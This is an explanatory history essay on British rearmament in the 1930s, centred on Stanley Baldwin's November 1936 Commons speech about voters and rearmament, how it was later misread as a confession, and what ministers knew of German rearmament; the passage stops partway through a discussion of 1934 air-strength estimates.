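# British Rearmament in the 1930s and the Fear of Alarming Voters

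## What was British rearmament, and how did it unfold between 1932 and 1939?

British rearmament was the expansion of the navy, army and air force between 1934 and 1939, after years of cuts. Spending on the three services rose from about £114 million a year to £382.5 million in four years. The economist Duncan Weldon, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, calls it the largest peacetime increase in British economic history. Historians still argue over whether rearmament came too late. Part of that argument is about a speech in November 1936, in which the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, said that a call to rearm two or three years earlier would have lost him an election.

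The National Government, a coalition formed in August 1931 after the economic slump broke up Ramsay MacDonald's Labour cabinet, held office from 1932 to 1939. MacDonald stayed on as prime minister, but most of his party went into opposition, and Conservatives held most of the coalition's seats. Baldwin, the Conservative leader, succeeded him in June 1935. Neville Chamberlain, chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister) since 1931, succeeded Baldwin in May 1937.

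Labour was the main opposition party. The Liberals had split, and Sir John Simon's group stayed in the government, while the official party, under Sir Herbert Samuel, left office in 1932 over tariffs and joined the opposition in 1933. Both opposition parties supported collective security through the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War, whose members were meant to act together against an aggressor by economic or military means. When the House of Commons debated the government's defence plans in March 1936, an amendment recorded in Hansard (1936), the parliamentary record, denied that armaments could secure peace and called for adherence to the League's Covenant and general disarmament. But Labour was divided. Phil Tinline recounts in *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026) that at the party's 1936 conference Hugh Dalton,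 one of its leading figures, wanted to press ahead with rearming, while the leader, Clement Attlee, feared that militarism could bring fascism to Britain.

People at the time often called all such views pacifism. Strictly, a pacifist rejects all war, but in the 1930s the word could also cover anyone who strongly wanted peace and disarmament, including supporters of the League who would have accepted military action against an aggressor. Between general elections, politicians judged the public mood partly from by-elections, which are votes in a single constituency to fill a seat whose member has died or resigned.

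The main dates run as follows. A White Paper is a document in which a government sets out its policy to Parliament.

- January 1933: Hitler becomes chancellor of Germany.
- October 1933: Germany leaves the Disarmament Conference and announces that it will leave the League. Labour wins a by-election at East Fulham, in London.
- July 1934: the government announces 41 more air force squadrons over five years.
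- March 1935: first defence White Paper.
- November 1935: general election. The National Government keeps a majority of more than 200 seats.
- March 1936: second White Paper. German troops enter the Rhineland, the border region that the peace treaty of 1919 had demilitarised.
- February 1937: third White Paper, and a plan to borrow for defence.
- March 1938: Germany annexes Austria.
- September 1938: at Munich, Britain and France agree to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.
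- September 1939: Germany invades Poland, and Britain declares war.

### The Ten Year Rule

Britain's forces were weak in 1932 partly because of a planning assumption made in 1919. The First World War had raised government debt from about 25 to about 135 per cent of national income, by Weldon's figures, and interest on it cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, against some £20 million in 1913. In August 1919 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that the country had to pay its interest and pensions and could hardly cut education, which left armaments to cut. That month ministers told the services to base their estimates, the yearly budgets they put to Parliament, on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force.

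The services and the Treasury read this differently. Crafts and Mills (2012), in *Rearmament to the Rescue?*, explain that it could mean either that each service had to be ready for a major war by 1929 or that preparations could not begin before then. The Treasury favoured the second reading and had won the argument by the later 1920s.

In 1928, with the original ten years nearly up, Chancellor of the Exchequer Winston Churchill persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's central planning body, to make the rule roll forward. The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928), which came before ministers that July, recommended assuming that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years", so the ten years started afresh every day. The committee was to review the assumption every year before the services drew up their estimates, and any department that came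 to doubt it had a duty to ask for an earlier review.

The rule's importance is disputed, and Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, finds that its impact was minimal. The defence spending totals that Chamberlain later gave Parliament, in Hansard (1934), fell only slowly, from £119.8 million in 1925-26 to £110 million in 1930-31, and prices were falling too. But a decade of thin budgets had weakened the forces. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the official war history, the army could mobilise six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in under three weeks in 1914, but only one infantry division and a cavalry brigade in the early 1930s. A modern cruiser with six-inch guns could outrange the coastal artillery of every port in the Empire.

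Britain abandoned the Ten Year Rule because of Japan rather than Germany. The Committee of Imperial Defence had reaffirmed the rule in June 1931. Three months later Japan began its conquest of Manchuria, and early in 1932 it attacked Shanghai, where Britain had large commercial interests that it could not protect without risking war. The Chiefs of Staff, the professional heads of the three services, asked ministers to cancel the rule. The Cabinet did so in March 1932, but added that this did not justify higher spending without regard to the "very serious financial and economic situation". Defence spending fell to £103 million the following financial year, its lowest point between the wars.

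### The Disarmament Conference

The Chiefs of Staff had also asked the government to start filling the gaps without waiting for the results of the Disarmament Conference, but ministers refused. The conference had opened in Geneva in February 1932, under the League of Nations, to negotiate a general limit on armaments.

British ministers wanted above all to limit air power. No likely enemy had a target as exposed as London, and nobody yet knew how to detect bombers early enough for fighters to intercept them. Baldwin's remark in 1932 that the bomber would always get through was reasonable given what was known at the time. If defence was hopeless, Britain could build a bomber force large enough to deter attack or try to abolish bombers by treaty, which promised to be much cheaper.

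The delegates failed to agree on a ban on bombers because no one could devise a formula to stop an aggressor from dropping bombs from other aircraft. Abolishing all military aircraft posed the same problem, since a country could use its airliners in war. After long discussion, the powers could not agree even on limits to the size or number of aircraft.

Meanwhile, ministers held that any major rearmament would be inappropriate, because Britain could hardly press other countries to cut their forces while it enlarged its own. According to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, they also hoped that an agreement would spare the country an expense they thought it could not afford. The government still approved completion of the naval base at Singapore, and the navy's plans for 1933 included four cruisers and nine destroyers.

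Germany's departure in October 1933 convinced the Cabinet that the conference would fail. The talks dragged on into 1934, but ministers took a first step without waiting for them to end.

### From repairs to rearmament

In November 1933 the Cabinet set up the Defence Requirements Committee (DRC) to advise on the worst deficiencies in Britain's defences. Its members were officials and service chiefs, under the Cabinet secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey. In February 1934 it proposed about £71 million of capital spending over five years, roughly half of it for the army. Ministers cut the total by about a third and the army's share by about half, but chose a larger air force than the committee had asked for.

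That choice suited the promise of air parity Baldwin had made in the spring, that Britain's air force would not be weaker than that of any country within striking distance. The July 1934 programme, Scheme A, aimed for 960 first-line aircraft based at home by the end of 1938 or early 1939. Within a year the government had replaced it with Scheme C, which set a target of 1,512 by the spring of 1937. Both schemes provided few reserves, so that much of the force would in effect have been for show.

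In the White Paper of March 1935 ministers announced that they could no longer safely postpone extra spending on armaments, but they did not commit themselves to any sums. Crafts and Mills treat this as the start of vigorous rearmament. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, another volume of the official history, puts the change later. According to Gibbs, the government was still completing plans from the 1920s when, in late July 1935, it told its advisers to work out what national defence would require by the spring of 1939. The advisers reported in November 1935, the month of the election, and ministers adopted their proposals early in 1936. So one can date the start of rearmament to 1934, 1935 or 1936, depending on whether one counts the first extra squadrons, the first public declaration or the first programme designed for the dangers of the 1930s.

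The 1936 White Paper covered new battleships, 20 more cruisers and four more infantry battalions, but again gave no total cost. Crafts (2012), in *UK Defence News, 1920-1938*, reports that the Cabinet had privately agreed to spend a little over £1,000 million in five years. Scheme F, the air force's part of the plan, called for more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years and much larger reserves. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, from the official history of war production, describes it as the first real measure of air expansion. But by the spring of 1938, two-thirds of the way through, the air force had received only 4,500 of those aircraft, some 3,000 of which had been ordered under earlier programmes.

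The public learned the scale of rearmament in February 1937, when ministers warned that defence would probably cost not much less than £1,500 million over five years and asked Parliament for power to borrow up to £400 million of it. They still kept the programme within financial limits and tried not to disturb ordinary trade. Those restraints weakened after Germany annexed Austria.

The Munich crisis then exposed gaps in Britain's air defences. Only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern aircraft, and London had about a third of the anti-aircraft guns and searchlights it was thought to need. A year later the air force had 39 operational fighter squadrons, 26 of them with Spitfires or Hurricanes, and a working chain of radar stations along the coast. Germany's seizure of Prague in March 1939 pushed the government further. That spring it introduced conscription,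 agreed to create a Ministry of Supply and doubled the borrowing limit to £800 million.

### What it cost

The table shows total defence spending for each British financial year (April to March), not adjusted for inflation. The totals come from Crafts, except the 1937-38 figure, which comes from Weldon. Weldon gives defence spending as a share of national income for only three of the years, so the last column adds a series from Chantrill's *UK Defence Spending Since World War II* that covers more years but gives lower figures.

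| Financial year | Spending (£ million) | Change on previous year | Share of national income (Weldon) | Share of GDP (Chantrill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932-33 | 103.0 | −4% | – | – |
| 1933-34 | 107.9 | +5% | – | – |
| 1934-35 | 113.9 | +6% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 1935-36 | 136.9 | +20% | – | 2.9% |
| 1936-37 | 186.1 | +36% | – | 3.7% |
| 1937-38 | 262 | +41% | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| 1938-39 | 382.5 | +46% | 7.7% | 4.6% |

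The last four totals add up to £967.5 million, which agrees with the £968 million a Treasury minister reported to Parliament (Hansard, 1948).

The two sets of shares diverge after 1936-37, almost certainly because Chantrill's leaves out spending funded by borrowing. Statista's figures for spending by service match Crafts's totals up to 1936-37, then fall short by about £65 million in 1937-38 and £128 million in 1938-39. The gaps total £193 million, exactly the sum the Treasury minister said had come from defence loans. Adding the loans raises Chantrill's last figure to about 6.8 per cent, close to the 6.9 per cent for 1938 that Paul Mason gives in the Council on Geostrategy's *Lessons from the 1930s*. The remaining difference from Weldon's 7.7 per cent probably comes from the measure of national income used. Weldon's shares are the better guide to the size of the effort because they include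 the borrowed money.

Spending also shifted from the navy towards the air force. In 1934 the navy received half of the defence budget, the army 35 per cent and the air force 15 per cent, according to the figures MacDonald gave Parliament (Hansard, 1934). *Early Replacement, 1934-1938* puts the air force's spending on equipment and stores alone at £9.4 million in 1933-34, less than half the navy's. By 1938-39 it had reached £109.9 million, compared with the navy's £82.9 million.

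## What did Baldwin say about voters and rearmament in November 1936?

By late 1936 the government had a large defence programme under way, and its Conservative critics wanted to know why it had not begun sooner. Winston Churchill, who had been Baldwin's chancellor of the exchequer in the 1920s but now held no office, asked him in the House of Commons on 12 November. Baldwin replied the same evening, and a few sentences of his reply later badly damaged his reputation.

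### Churchill's attack

Two days earlier Sir Thomas Inskip, whom Baldwin had made Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence that March, had spoken of the years that the locust had eaten, a biblical phrase for wasted time. Hansard records that Churchill asked which years those were. He started from 1933, when Hitler took power and German rearmament became public knowledge. He recalled that the Conservative conference that autumn had unanimously declared its "grave anxiety" about imperial defence and told the chancellor that the country would cheerfully bear the necessary taxes.

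Much of the speech was about the air force. Ministers had promised 124 squadrons for home defence by the end of March 1937, and Inskip had just admitted to 80. Churchill said that even if each had its full 12 aircraft, Britain had 960 against at least 1,500 in Germany, or two-thirds of the parity Baldwin had promised in 1934. He described the government as "decided only to be undecided, resolved to be irresolute, adamant for drift", and asked for a parliamentary inquiry.

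Churchill was more generous to Baldwin about the election of November 1935 than his later books suggest. He said Baldwin had begun to speak seriously about defence in the summer of 1935 and had "fought, and largely won, the General Election upon that issue". But he also complained that nobody could tell what Baldwin intended, because Baldwin had promised both an air force equal to the strongest within reach and "no great armaments".

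Churchill then turned to an excuse he had heard, that the government had no mandate for rearmament until that election. He called this "wholly inadmissible". He said the duty of ministers to keep the public safe "is absolute and requires no mandate", and that they had enormous majorities in both Houses anyway. He argued that if they had ordered machine tools and other preliminary work before the election, they would have saved more than nine months, and that the cost, perhaps two million pounds, was too small to cause a serious political quarrel at home or abroad.

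### Baldwin's reply

Most of Baldwin's speech concerned aircraft orders, engine factories and his reasons for not creating a Ministry of Supply. After discussing the factories and before turning to the ministry, he addressed the delay in rearmament. He began by conceding, "We started late".

Baldwin said first that they had all cut the services between 1924 and 1929, "including the Chancellor of the Exchequer", who was then Churchill. They had hoped for disarmament, expected no major war within ten years, and wanted to protect the country's finances. So the disagreement was about the years from 1933. The financial crisis of 1931 and 1932 explained part of the late start, but "there was another reason".

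That reason was public opinion. Baldwin had often said that a democracy is always two years behind a dictator, and he thought events had proved it. He said he would give his own views "with an appalling frankness". He and his friends had been worried about Europe since 1933, but the Disarmament Conference was still sitting then, and pacifist feeling was probably stronger than at any time since the war. "I am speaking of 1933 and 1934", he added. He reminded the House of the East Fulham by-election in autumn 1933. In his view, the government had lost it on the pacifist issue alone, and the crowd had mobbed its candidate for a guarded reference to defence.

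Baldwin said that, as leader of a great party, he had asked himself what chance there was that this feeling would change enough "within the next year or two" for the country to give a mandate for rearmament. In the famous passage that followed, he imagined calling an election and telling voters that Germany was rearming and Britain had to do the same. He asked whether "this pacific democracy" would have "rallied to that cry at that moment", and said that nothing, from his point of view, could have made "the loss of the election" more certain.

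Baldwin went on to say that the country had learned of its danger from events in the winter of 1934-35, and that he had then chosen "a moment perhaps less unfortunate than another might have been" for the election. The government won a large majority and, he said, a mandate for something that "no one, 12 months before, would have believed possible".

Baldwin also answered Churchill's claim that ministers needed no mandate. He said that using the government's earlier majority to arm without one would have "defeated entirely the end I had in view". He did not explain how, and he allowed that he might be wrong. A few years later, he argued in private that heavy rearmament on thin evidence would have split the country and endangered the re-election of the only group of parties committed to national defence. The historian Philip Williamson draws on these conversations in *Baldwin's Reputation*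 (2004).

So Baldwin was arguing that the country's defence depended on his side winning. That belief suited him as a party leader, but it isn't absurd, since Labour and the Liberals were opposing the government's arms programme. The argument is weaker as an answer to Churchill's example of the machine tools. Baldwin remarked that Churchill had been "more modest to-day" in mentioning only a couple of million pounds, and then defended himself against a much larger demand. He never explained why a small order that few voters would have noticed had to wait for an election.

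### Which election did he mean?

Under the hostile reading, Baldwin confessed that he knew in 1935 that Britain must rearm and kept quiet to win that year's election. Reginald Bassett, who taught politics at the London School of Economics, attacked this reading in the *Cambridge Journal* in November 1948. He argued that the election Baldwin said he would have lost was an imaginary one in 1933 or 1934. *A Spectator's Notebook* (1948), a column in the London weekly *The Spectator*, summarised the article for a wider public and agreed with it. The column framed the question as which moment Baldwin meant by "at that moment".

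Baldwin had said a few sentences before that he was speaking of 1933 and 1934. The rest of the passage fits those dates, since he moved from a by-election in 1933 to the feeling it expressed, then to an appeal made while that feeling lasted, then to the events that changed it. On the hostile reading, he also contradicted himself within a minute or so, saying first that a call to rearm in November 1935 meant certain defeat and then that he had won a mandate to rearm that same month. A listener might think the second claim false, but Baldwin plainly made it.

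Baldwin's phrase "within the next year or two" slightly helps the critics' case. Counted from the Fulham defeat, that period runs to the autumn of 1935, so the fear he described covered most of the time before the election he actually fought. But he said the fear had passed by then.

Readers of The Spectator sent in objections to Bassett's case, and The Spectator answered three of them the following week, with mixed success.

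The first was that Baldwin had never denied the charge. The columnist replied that there had been nothing to deny, since everybody understood the speech at the time, and that Baldwin had later retired from party politics. The point about retirement is fair, as Baldwin left office in May 1937 and had promised to keep out of party controversy. But not everybody understood the speech. Several people accused him within weeks, and he answered some of them in a speech in Glasgow.

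Another reader objected that Baldwin could not have called an election in 1933 or 1934, because MacDonald was prime minister. The columnist answered that Baldwin led the Conservative majority and could have forced one whenever he liked. That is probably true, and Baldwin spoke of his position as "the leader of a great party". But Baldwin's example was artificial, because the Parliament elected in 1931 could sit until 1936 and the government did not need an election to spend more on defence, as Churchill had been saying.

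The third objection was that Baldwin really did fight the 1935 election on a programme of peace. The columnist replied by quoting Churchill as saying in the same debate that Baldwin fought and won the election on rearmament. This is good evidence, because Churchill was an opponent and spoke before Baldwin did, less than a year after the vote. But the columnist left out the word "largely" and Churchill's next remark, that he and other members were "much baffled" by Baldwin's assurances about armaments. Churchill was saying that Baldwin had asked for rearmament but had been unclear about how much.

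### The sentence about "certain courses"

One sentence in the speech is awkward for both sides. Just after saying that he had picked his moment and won a large majority, Baldwin said he could conceive that "at that time, by advocating certain courses", the government would have been "a great deal less successful".

"That time" makes better sense as a reference to the 1935 election, which Baldwin had just mentioned, than to 1933 and 1934. He had already said that defeat in those years was certain, and "less successful" would be an odd way to repeat it. On this reading, he meant that the government won by a large margin and would have won by a smaller one if it had advocated something else. He did not say what, but since he was talking about arms, he most likely meant rearmament on a larger scale or a blunter demand for it.

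If so, Bassett's reading is incomplete. Baldwin claimed to have asked for a mandate in 1935, but he also hinted that he had shaped the request to suit the voters. This is well short of the hostile reading, since he spoke of a smaller victory, not a defeat, and of courses he had not advocated, not a policy he had hidden. It also fits Williamson's account of the campaign planning, in which Chamberlain wanted rearmament to be the dominant issue and Baldwin preferred to present it as support for Britain's international obligations. They differed over presentation, not substance. In any case, what Baldwin told voters in 1935 is better evidence of how candid he was than a vague sentence he spoke a year later.

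Bassett cleared Baldwin of deceit in 1935 but left him open to another charge by taking the speech to mean that ministers had decided in 1933-34 to postpone both rearmament and a general election. Williamson thinks this is a mistake, because Baldwin was describing what would have happened if he had appealed to voters for rearmament, not a decision anyone had taken. Baldwin's son Windham went further, arguing in a 1955 defence of his father that nobody in government had put off heavy rearmament in those years, because nobody thought anything beyond the successive increases in the air force was necessary or desirable. He said that information about German arms was uncertain, Britain was obliged to seek disarmament, and an agreement still seemed possible.

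They may well be right about the history, but Bassett had some excuse for his reading. Baldwin told the Commons that he was offering "an explanation of my action". He had said he asked himself what chance he had of a mandate to rearm, and he gave the poor chance as a reason for starting late. Taken at his word, he was saying the voters' mood had delayed rearmament.

The speech is poor evidence of whether fear of alarming voters had actually affected rearmament. Baldwin was recalling his thoughts of two or three years before, while answering an opponent who had just ridiculed him in debate. He kept no diary and seldom put political business on paper, and Williamson knows of no surviving remark that Baldwin made about the East Fulham by-election at the time. The only way to test his account is to compare it with what the Cabinet and its committees were doing.

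### What people made of it at the time

Baldwin's colleagues were bewildered and, according to Williamson, thought he had given a misleadingly weak account of their record. He had told the House that the government did nothing before the election that might count as arming without a mandate, "except the slightly increased air programme". But before the vote it had twice enlarged its plans for the air force and had argued for general rearmament in the White Paper of March 1935. A week after the speech, Lord Halifax, a senior minister, told the House of Lords that the government had lost no time in its defence preparations and had made the case for more before the election.

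Conservative critics such as Leo Amery and Lord Lloyd took Baldwin's remarks as a confession that for electoral reasons the government had "never faced rearmament" before 1935. They had less reason than most to be surprised, because they and Churchill had been in a deputation on defence that met him privately in July 1936. He told them much the same thing then, and put it better. He also said he had won the election with a "perfectly free hand on arms".

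Baldwin defended himself in Glasgow the following week. The *New Zealand Herald*'s *Mr. Baldwin's Speech* (1936) reports that he said he had "nothing to withdraw and nothing to retract". He said the government of 1934 had no mandate for a large programme, and he did not think anyone in the country believed it could have won one then. In his account, people changed their minds after Germany rejected the treaty limits on its forces and brought back conscription, and after Italy went to war against Abyssinia. The voters then gave "a verdict in favour of rearmament", at what he still believed was the earliest possible moment.

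Baldwin's dates had shifted slightly. In the Commons he had credited the change to events in the winter of 1934-35, whereas Germany brought back conscription in March 1935 and Italy invaded Abyssinia that October, a few weeks before polling day. The Glasgow speech supports Bassett on the main point. Baldwin placed the missing mandate in 1934 and the successful appeal in 1935, nine days or less after the speech in which he is supposed to have said otherwise. But the newspaper's correspondent, introducing the report, wrote that by Baldwin's account the government "would have lost the last election" if it had declared two years earlier that Britain must rearm. The correspondent had no evident wish to harm Baldwin, but was already starting to confuse the hypothetical election with the real one.

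The far left made the reverse of the charge that later became standard. In *Labour and Armaments*, a pamphlet for the Communist Party, William Rust (1937) accused Baldwin of a "Great Deception", saying he had sworn loyalty to the League of Nations in 1935 to win the votes of people who wanted peace, while hiding a "colossal arms plan". In Rust's account, the deceived voters got more weapons than they had expected. Rust also altered the speech so that Baldwin answered his own question with "Not at that moment", and left out the sentence that dated that moment to 1933 and 1934.

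The grievance behind this was real and older than the speech. Rust quoted the Labour leader, Clement Attlee, who had complained in October 1936 that the government used Labour's support for League action against Italy to win the election and "then they betrayed us". People combined this complaint with the charge that Baldwin had kept rearmament from the voters, though someone could believe the first without the second. In The Spectator (1949), Bassett quoted a new history of the Labour Party by G. D. H. Cole, a professor at Oxford. Cole wrote that Baldwin had deceived the electors into thinking he would stand by the League, so that he would be free to rearm without it, and that Baldwin had "practically admitted all this" in a speech to the Conservative Party. Bassett asked which speech Cole meant.

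### How the confession became the accepted history

The story gained force in 1938. Germany had annexed Austria, Britain and Germany were now both arming on a huge scale, and the British programmes of three years earlier looked small. That year Churchill published a collection of his speeches on defence, *Arms and the Covenant*, edited by his son Randolph, which included an extract from Baldwin's reply. Williamson compared the extract with Hansard. It omits Baldwin's reminder that Churchill had shared in the cuts of the 1920s, and it has four other gaps that affect the meaning, only one of which is marked. It also ends before Baldwin says that the government won a mandate in 1935, so a reader would suppose he had never asked for one.

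The book also omitted Churchill's statement, in his own speech of the same day, that Baldwin had fought and largely won the election on rearmament. It was among some 230 words cut without any indication, although an editorial note assured readers that nothing of Churchill's had been left out for reasons of "political inconvenience". Williamson thinks the shortened extract was almost certainly the source of later misquotations. Churchill's official biographer was still using it in 1976.

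Others also used the story for their own purposes. Supporters of Neville Chamberlain said that Baldwin's refusal to rearm had left Chamberlain no choice but to appease Germany. They overlooked that Chamberlain, as chancellor, had set the limits on arms spending in 1934-35. On the day Britain declared war, Peter Howard wrote in the *Sunday Express* that Baldwin had not told voters the truth in 1935.

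Howard wrote *Guilty Men* with two other journalists, Michael Foot and Frank Owen, in the summer of 1940, under the name "Cato". All three worked for the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook, an enemy of Baldwin's since 1923. The British army had just escaped from Dunkirk without most of its equipment, and the three men wanted to drive Chamberlain and his associates out of Churchill's new coalition. They blamed the army's shortages on successive ministers going back to 1929. *Guilty Men* presented the speech of November 1936 as a statement about the 1935 election, and its first printings misdated the East Fulham by-election to 1935, two years late. The error makes the hostile reading look natural, because it puts the frightening by-election in the same year as the general election. Later printings in 1940 corrected the date, but a 1998 reprint has the original error, without comment.

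Time's *Books True Bill* reported that when some booksellers refused to handle Cato's book in the usual way, news dealers took it over and sold 50,000 copies in three weeks. The Spectator's review, *Guilty Men* (1940), called Cato unfair for blaming politicians for the army's misfortunes in Flanders, but found "all too much truth" in the charge that successive ministries had failed to restore the country's defences. The American review service Kirkus Reviews (1940) described Baldwin as "refusing to rearm for fear of losing an election".

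Foot knew at first hand that it was untrue, because he had stood for Labour in 1935 and attacked Baldwin during the campaign for seeking "a mandate for rearmament". The historian A. L. Rowse, who accused Baldwin in 1941 of betraying the British people, had told voters as a Labour candidate in 1935 that Britain was already perfectly well equipped for defence. Ernest Bevin, the trade union leader and wartime minister, had earlier told Baldwin how angry he was that one man should take the blame for a national failure, but in April 1945, with an election coming, he said that the Conservatives had won in 1935 on "a self-confessed lie".

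In *The Gathering Storm*, the first volume of his war memoir *The Second World War*, Churchill (1948) again used the cut version of the speech. By Williamson's account, he called it an avowal that Baldwin "had not done his duty in regard to national safety" because he feared losing the election. He quoted many of his own warnings from the 1930s but none of Baldwin's, and he left out the defence White Papers of 1935, 1936 and 1937. An index entry for Baldwin reads "confesses putting party before country". Churchill's publishers prepared the entry without his approval, but it fairly summarises the page it refers to, and it became as well known as anything in the text.

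Bassett's article appeared the same year and had little effect. Baldwin had chosen G. M. Young to write his biography, hoping Young would defend him. In his 1952 book, Young printed the index entry near the beginning, accepted the shortened version of the speech and dismissed Bassett's article as "of no importance". He did so although he had been allowed to read the Cabinet's records, which almost no other writer had. He never asked for the papers of the defence committees, where the evidence on rearmament was.

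People who tried to correct the story sometimes got it wrong themselves. A correspondent of The Spectator (1950) was still explaining that Baldwin meant "a hypothetical election". Five years later Hugh Gaitskell, soon to be Labour leader, spoke of the biggest political deceit "since Stanley Baldwin sealed his lips in 1935". The Spectator's *A Spectator's Notebook* (1955) replied that he ought to know better, and quoted the 1936 speech. But the columnist mistakenly thought Baldwin had been speaking about the Fulham by-election, and J. C. Maxwell (1955) corrected the mistake in a letter to the editor, *Baldwin and Rearmament*.

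### Why it suited every party

According to Williamson, the story survived because it was useful. Blaming a few named men for the failure to arm the country spared every party, class and newspaper from blame. Labour and the Liberals had opposed all rearmament until October 1935, purely national rearmament until July 1937 and conscription in May 1939, and they could now stop mentioning it. Beaverbrook's newspapers had backed appeasement and assured their readers until August 1939 that there would be no war. The Conservatives had the most to lose, but the story included good Conservatives as well as guilty ones, and after 1940 the best of them, Churchill, was their leader. They could hardly defend Baldwin's record without contradicting him.

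The coalition of May 1940 also brought together people who had opposed each other throughout the 1930s, and a shared account of past failure helped to justify it. By 1948 Churchill had a further motive, because he was warning the world about the Soviet Union, and those warnings carried more weight the more completely Baldwin's government had ignored his earlier ones.

Williamson has also written a sympathetic book about Baldwin, and he drew on the Baldwin family's papers. He partly infers why people repeated the story, since people rarely record that they are repeating one because it is convenient, and a convenient story can still be true. But the cuts in Churchill's extract, the wrong date in *Guilty Men* and the election speeches of Foot and Rowse are matters of record. Williamson blames some of the confusion on Baldwin's clumsy original speech, which Baldwin in later years called stupid.

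The story survived partly because the government's papers for the 1930s stayed closed to historians until the late 1960s. By then most specialists had stopped believing that Baldwin had made a confession, and were arguing instead about whether the government rearmed fast enough. The story lasted longer among the public. In the early 1980s several Conservative MPs proposed a statue of Baldwin for the lobby of the House of Commons. Michael Foot, by then leader of the Labour Party, blocked it, and he was still citing *Guilty Men*.

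## What did ministers know about the German threat, and when?

Baldwin told the Commons in November 1936 that he and his friends had been worried about Europe since 1933, and the government's papers support this. By February 1934 the ambassador in Berlin had told ministers that Hitler's government was set on rearming, and their defence advisers had told them that Germany was the enemy to prepare for and might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939. Nobody could tell them whether Hitler would fight, how many aircraft he had, or how much time Britain had left. In public, ministers and their critics argued mostly about the number of aircraft.

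### The Berlin embassy's reports

In January 1936 Anthony Eden, the new foreign secretary, sent the Cabinet *The German Danger* (1936), a collection of reports that the Berlin embassy had written since Hitler came to power. Ministers had already seen most of them.

The earliest evidence is a despatch of 26 April 1933 from Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, when Hitler had been chancellor for less than three months. Rumbold summarised *Mein Kampf*, Hitler's statement of his beliefs from the 1920s, for London. Hitler had written that a nation that stops fighting is doomed, and that Germany would recover its lost provinces only by force of arms. He also wanted Germany to look for new territory in Russia and the Baltic States, taking on its enemies one at a time. Rumbold did not know how far Hitler would act on these "fantastic proposals", but he thought Hitler could not abandon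 the main ones.

Rumbold expected Hitler to keep declaring his love of peace, because the plans would take several years and Germany could not risk war before they were complete. Hitler was then saying that he wanted ten years of peace, which Rumbold took to mean peace until Germany was so strong that nobody could challenge it "without serious and irksome preparations". Rumbold also predicted that foreigners would find it increasingly hard to find out what was happening in Germany.

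Rumbold's warning was about the peace of Europe more than the safety of Britain. In *Mein Kampf* Hitler named England and Italy as Germany's only possible allies, and the land he wanted lay to the east. On Rumbold's evidence, Britain might have to fight because Germany had attacked another country.

Rumbold's successor, Sir Eric Phipps, was less certain about Hitler. In late October 1933, eleven days after Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference, he reported that most observers in Berlin thought Hitler's wish for peace was sincere. Phipps himself had been struck by Hitler's tone on the radio. He could believe that the German government was not planning a war, but he added that the future was "quite another matter", because the government was raising young Germans on military displays and false history. In November he doubted whether Hitler himself knew how far he still held the views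 in *Mein Kampf*. Phipps argued that if Britain treated the book as Hitler's programme, the logical policy was to attack Germany first. He preferred to get Hitler's signature on an agreement, which "by some odd kink in his mental make-up" Hitler might feel obliged to honour.

A minister could take the embassy's reports seriously and still want to negotiate, as Eden did. He thought it vital to "hasten and complete our own rearmament", but he also wanted to find out whether Britain could reach an honourable and safe arrangement with Hitler.

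Eden believed that the reports, read as a series, showed German policy developing steadily along lines fixed in advance. But he chose them with hindsight. Of the 24 political papers in the collection, 16 date from 1935 and only three from 1934. A minister who received them one at a time, among much other business, would have seen less of a pattern. Even in 1936 Eden called the form and direction of German expansion the "one still doubtful factor". Ministers had good reason to believe by the end of 1933 that Germany was rearming, but two years later they still did not know where it would use its arms.

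### The "ultimate potential enemy"

The Defence Requirements Committee first met on 14 November 1933. It started from the Committee of Imperial Defence's recent opinion that the chief danger for the moment was in the Far East. But its members soon decided, as *Disarmament and Rearmament* recounts, that Germany was the "ultimate potential enemy". Sir Warren Fisher, the head of the Treasury and a member of the committee, had used much the same phrase in a paper that January.

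The committee thought Germany plainly intended to rearm and to pursue its aims without deferring to its neighbours, though it had no evidence that Germany was thinking of attacking Britain or the Empire. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help defend the frontiers Germany shared with France and Belgium. The committee argued that the stronger Germany became, the more likely Britain was to have to keep that promise in dangerous circumstances. The General Staff, the army's planners, believed that Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939.

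Ministers cut the programme that the committee based on this finding, but they confirmed the finding itself in Cabinet discussions in March and April 1934. In July the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons that Britain still had a vital interest in the security of the Low Countries, which was part of the committee's case for a larger army.

The committee also urged ministers to tell the public about measures to protect civilians from air raids, which officials had been studying in secret since 1925. Nine months later Churchill complained in the Commons that ministers had done nothing on the subject, and said he understood the reason was "the fear of frightening the population". He was reporting what he had heard, and he had an interest in making ministers look timid. But his complaint suggests that people near the government thought at the time that fear of public alarm was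 holding back at least one kind of precaution.

### The promise of air parity

Baldwin promised air parity on 8 March 1934, in the debate on the yearly air force budget, though some accounts date the promise to May. Hansard (1934) records several members welcoming the pledge later that evening. A month later, MacDonald referred a questioner to the statement of air policy Baldwin had made "on 8th March" (Hansard, 1934).

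A year later, in a speech reprinted by the International Churchill Society (1935), Churchill read back to the House the pledge that Britain would not remain "in a position inferior to any country within striking distance of our shores".

The promise depended on the disarmament talks. One member who welcomed it took Baldwin to mean that Britain would build up to the level of other countries if they refused to come down to Britain's. Another, speaking as a Londoner, feared that one conference would follow another while other nations kept building, and asked ministers to limit how long they would wait. They set no limit, but in July they announced the first expansion of the air force.

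### Churchill and Baldwin in November 1934

By then the Air Ministry, the department in charge of the air force, believed that Germany was aiming for 576 first-line aircraft by the beginning of October 1935 and 900 by the end of that year. First-line aircraft are those in fighting squadrons, not reserves or training machines. Information that arrived in October and November 1934 pointed to a second stage, with 1,368 first-line aircraft by October 1936. The ministry assumed at first that each German squadron had 12 first-line aircraft. It later decided that three of the 12 were reserves, which lowered the October 1936 figure to 1,026.

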